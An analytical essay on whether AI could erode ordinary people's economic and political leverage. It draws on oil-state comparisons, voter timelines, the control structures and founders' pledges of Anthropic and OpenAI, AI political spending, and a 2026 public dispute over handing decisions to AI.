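In a democracy, people can influence how the gains are divided by voting, but their votes may count for less if governments and companies no longer need the voters for anything else. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes Amodei as saying that democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

Strikes are the simplest form of this leverage. If the engineers who run a power grid walk out, the government has to bargain with them within hours, but it would not have to if AI could run the grid.

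Taxes give a government a reason to look after people even when workers aren't striking. Suppose an extra year of school costs the government $15,000 and raises a worker's pay by $3,000 a year for 40 years. A 30 percent tax on the extra pay brings in $36,000, so the schooling pays for itself. If AI makes the extra skill worthless to employers, the government recovers none of the $15,000 and needs some other reason to educate people.

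Governments also need soldiers and police. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government risks a coup if it badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from. Amodei similarly worries that an automated army of drones might obey an unlawful order that trained people would be more likely to refuse.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an ancient precedent for technology shifting power in this way. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have good weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and both power and wealth then became more evenly spread.

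Drago and Laine expect AI to shift power back to a few people. A government that got most of its money from AI companies would have little financial reason to pay for schools or unemployment benefits, and competition with other countries would push it to spend on more AI instead. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

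Kulveit and colleagues worry that no one will end up in charge, which would leave people with nobody to bargain with, unlike in Drago and Laine's scenario. Companies would hand decisions to AI because their rivals had done so, and governments would do the same to keep up with other governments. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms.

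### Oil states and pensioners

Oil and mining states are the closest thing to a test of the leverage argument, because their governments can fund much of their spending without taxing workers. According to Drago and Laine, Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway has one of the highest living standards in the world. In Congo, an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

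Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies, but most Norwegian adults still work, and about 70 percent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway's success therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large windfall, but not whether they can survive most people becoming economically useless.

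Countries can share gains without strong democracy. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think autocrats share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, Oman supports the argument that people need some kind of leverage. Drago and Laine add that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts much less threatening.

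The small Gulf states fit less well with the idea that power comes from economic usefulness. In Qatar, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work but have very little power, while citizens get the free schooling and the well-paid government jobs. However, Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens, so its rulers can afford to be generous to all of them.

Pensioners are another counterexample. They can't strike or serve as soldiers, but rich countries spend roughly 8 percent of GDP on public pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, which suggests that votes can be enough. Workers also support public pensions because they expect to retire one day. If a few owners of AI companies paid for everyone else, the owners would have no such reason to support the payments.

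### How long would voters have?

Voters could try to secure a share of the gains while governments still need them, just as Norway had its institutions in place before it found oil. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, they would have a few years, because workers still receive about 45 percent of income in 2030. If taxes were 30 percent on wages and 15 percent on other income, wages would then provide 62 percent of government revenue, compared with 75 percent when workers received 60 percent of income. Americans will also elect a new Congress in 2028 and 2030.

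Physical workers may keep their leverage for longer than office workers. Electricians could even gain leverage, since a strike could stop datacentre construction. Governments will also need human soldiers and police until robots can do those jobs, which could take decades if robots develop as slowly as self-driving cars did.

But the time available could be much shorter. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years. Amodei thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to the "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act.

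Voters also tend to wait until a problem affects them. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Waiting is reasonable when voters can correct a mistake later, but much riskier if people lose their leverage along with their jobs. Ball worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion.

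Any share of the gains that voters win also has to last. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) repeats James Madison's question of whether it is enough to trust "parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". Alaska's constitution has protected the capital in the state's oil fund since 1976, but it doesn't guarantee the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

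Shares in people's own names would probably be harder to take back than a yearly payment, because courts protect private property and every other owner has an interest in keeping that protection. This is an argument for setting up capital accounts early.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI?

A few private individuals will make some of the decisions about AI profits unless governments step in. Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with how power has concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

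When Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors bought about $107 billion of shares, including a private sale to suppliers, but got almost no control. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so they can choose all three if they agree.

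The founders' share carries the same majority on almost everything else shareholders vote on. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

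Without this share, the founders would have far fewer votes. Amodei owns only about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

The trust can restrain the founders but has no claim on profits. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Members can renew their one-year terms indefinitely and fill vacancies themselves, so nobody outside the company elects them.

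Some suppliers may have influence without votes. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, both in non-voting shares. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers also govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says this matters more than OpenAI's non-profit foundation. That seems doubtful. OpenAI's business has the same legal form, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so members of the public who think Anthropic is neglecting humanity cannot.

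When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its foundation received a 26 percent stake (approximately), then worth roughly $130 billion, and the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. Anthropic's trust has votes but no financial stake. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds about 5 percent of the shares, worth around $70 billion at the offer price, without voting rights.

OpenAI's foundation has more formal power than the company, but almost the same people sat on both boards after the reorganisation, which makes it less likely that one would overrule the other. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also intervene if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose.

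Each of these boards could divide at most a small part of the gains. The gross profit needed to justify Anthropic's earlier $965 billion valuation is at most about 2 percent of what AI adds to yearly American output in the company's extreme scenario. Boards can also lower prices, but a company that gives up too much profit may be unable to pay for its next model.

### What can a pledge guarantee?

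Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so the pledges total roughly $112 billion. That is a lot for philanthropy, but it would pay for a basic income of $1,000 a month for all American adults for only about two weeks.

The pledges make it more likely that the money will do some good, but they don't determine when the founders will give it, who will receive it or what the shares will be worth by then. Probably nobody can enforce the promise unless a founder puts the shares into a trust or signs a contract with a recipient. The founders would also keep their power. Lichtenberg points out that they could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

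OpenAI's history is a good reason not to rely on such promises. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to the non-profit. A reorganisation in 2025 removed that limit and gave the non-profit ordinary shares instead. The non-profit may gain more from the shares if OpenAI's profits are large but not extreme, because investors might never have reached the limit. But the limit was meant for extreme profits, when it would have mattered most.

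A company can drop a promise when it needs new investors, which is when the promise is hardest to keep. A law would be harder to drop, since lawmakers would have to vote publicly to repeal it.

### Public opinion and campaign money

Many Americans are already unhappy about the AI boom. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026, 57 percent opposed a datacentre in their community, and 77 percent worried that datacentres would raise electricity costs (cited in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Castro adds that more recent polls found broad support for greater oversight of AI.

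Amodei sees the hostility to datacentres as mostly an outlet for wider economic fears. If he is right, politicians could win votes by promising to share the gains. But it is much easier to organise local opposition to a datacentre than national support for a tax, and blocking datacentres may reduce the gains without sharing them.

AI companies and their backers have also put money into politics. Leading the Future, a group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from supporters including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

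These groups entered the 2026 campaign mainly to fight over safety rules and whether states may regulate AI. Taxes and benefits were much smaller reasons, but the groups could easily turn to taxes later. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $20 million of revenue in less than three hours. Kurz (2024) argues in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* that companies with lasting technological dominance gain political power as well as profits, and cheap political influence is one way this could happen.

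AI companies don't all want the same laws, which limits what they can achieve with political spending. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose their safety practices, and it has put forward its own plan for mandatory testing. The companies would be much more likely to unite against a proposal to take half of every large AI company's shares.

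### Should AI make the decisions?

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should decide such questions at all. An Axios report on 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), linked the dispute to views inside Anthropic. According to Mills, some Anthropic employees think that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They reason, much as advocates of self-driving cars do, that once AI reliably makes better decisions than people, keeping people in charge causes avoidable deaths.

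Mills also collected Amodei's own remarks. In February, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps using principles derived from human values. But he had also said that people would often want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

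Executives at other companies had already objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

On the day the report came out, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security is worth giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

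He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. In his view, they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". According to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei.

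Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

"Surrendering free will" is a much stronger phrase than anything Mills quotes from Amodei, so his complaint about it seems fair. Most of the quoted remarks are about tasks or particular fields such as medicine and defence. But in the passage about distributing resources, Amodei suggests, as one possibility among several, that an AI could decide which people deserve a reward. Such an AI would be governing people, which is hard to reconcile with the position he took in November.

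The line between doing a task and governing is also less clear than it sounds. Suppose a legislature votes to pay every adult an equal share of a tax on AI profits. An AI that calculates and sends the payments is doing a task, but if it also chooses the tax rate or decides who has earned a larger payment, it is governing.

Many real cases would fall in between. A legislature might ask an AI to draft the whole budget and then approve it unchanged because no member understood it well enough to improve it. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this, with politicians formally in charge but dependent on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The legislature could still reject the budget, but it would probably have to ask an AI to write the next one.
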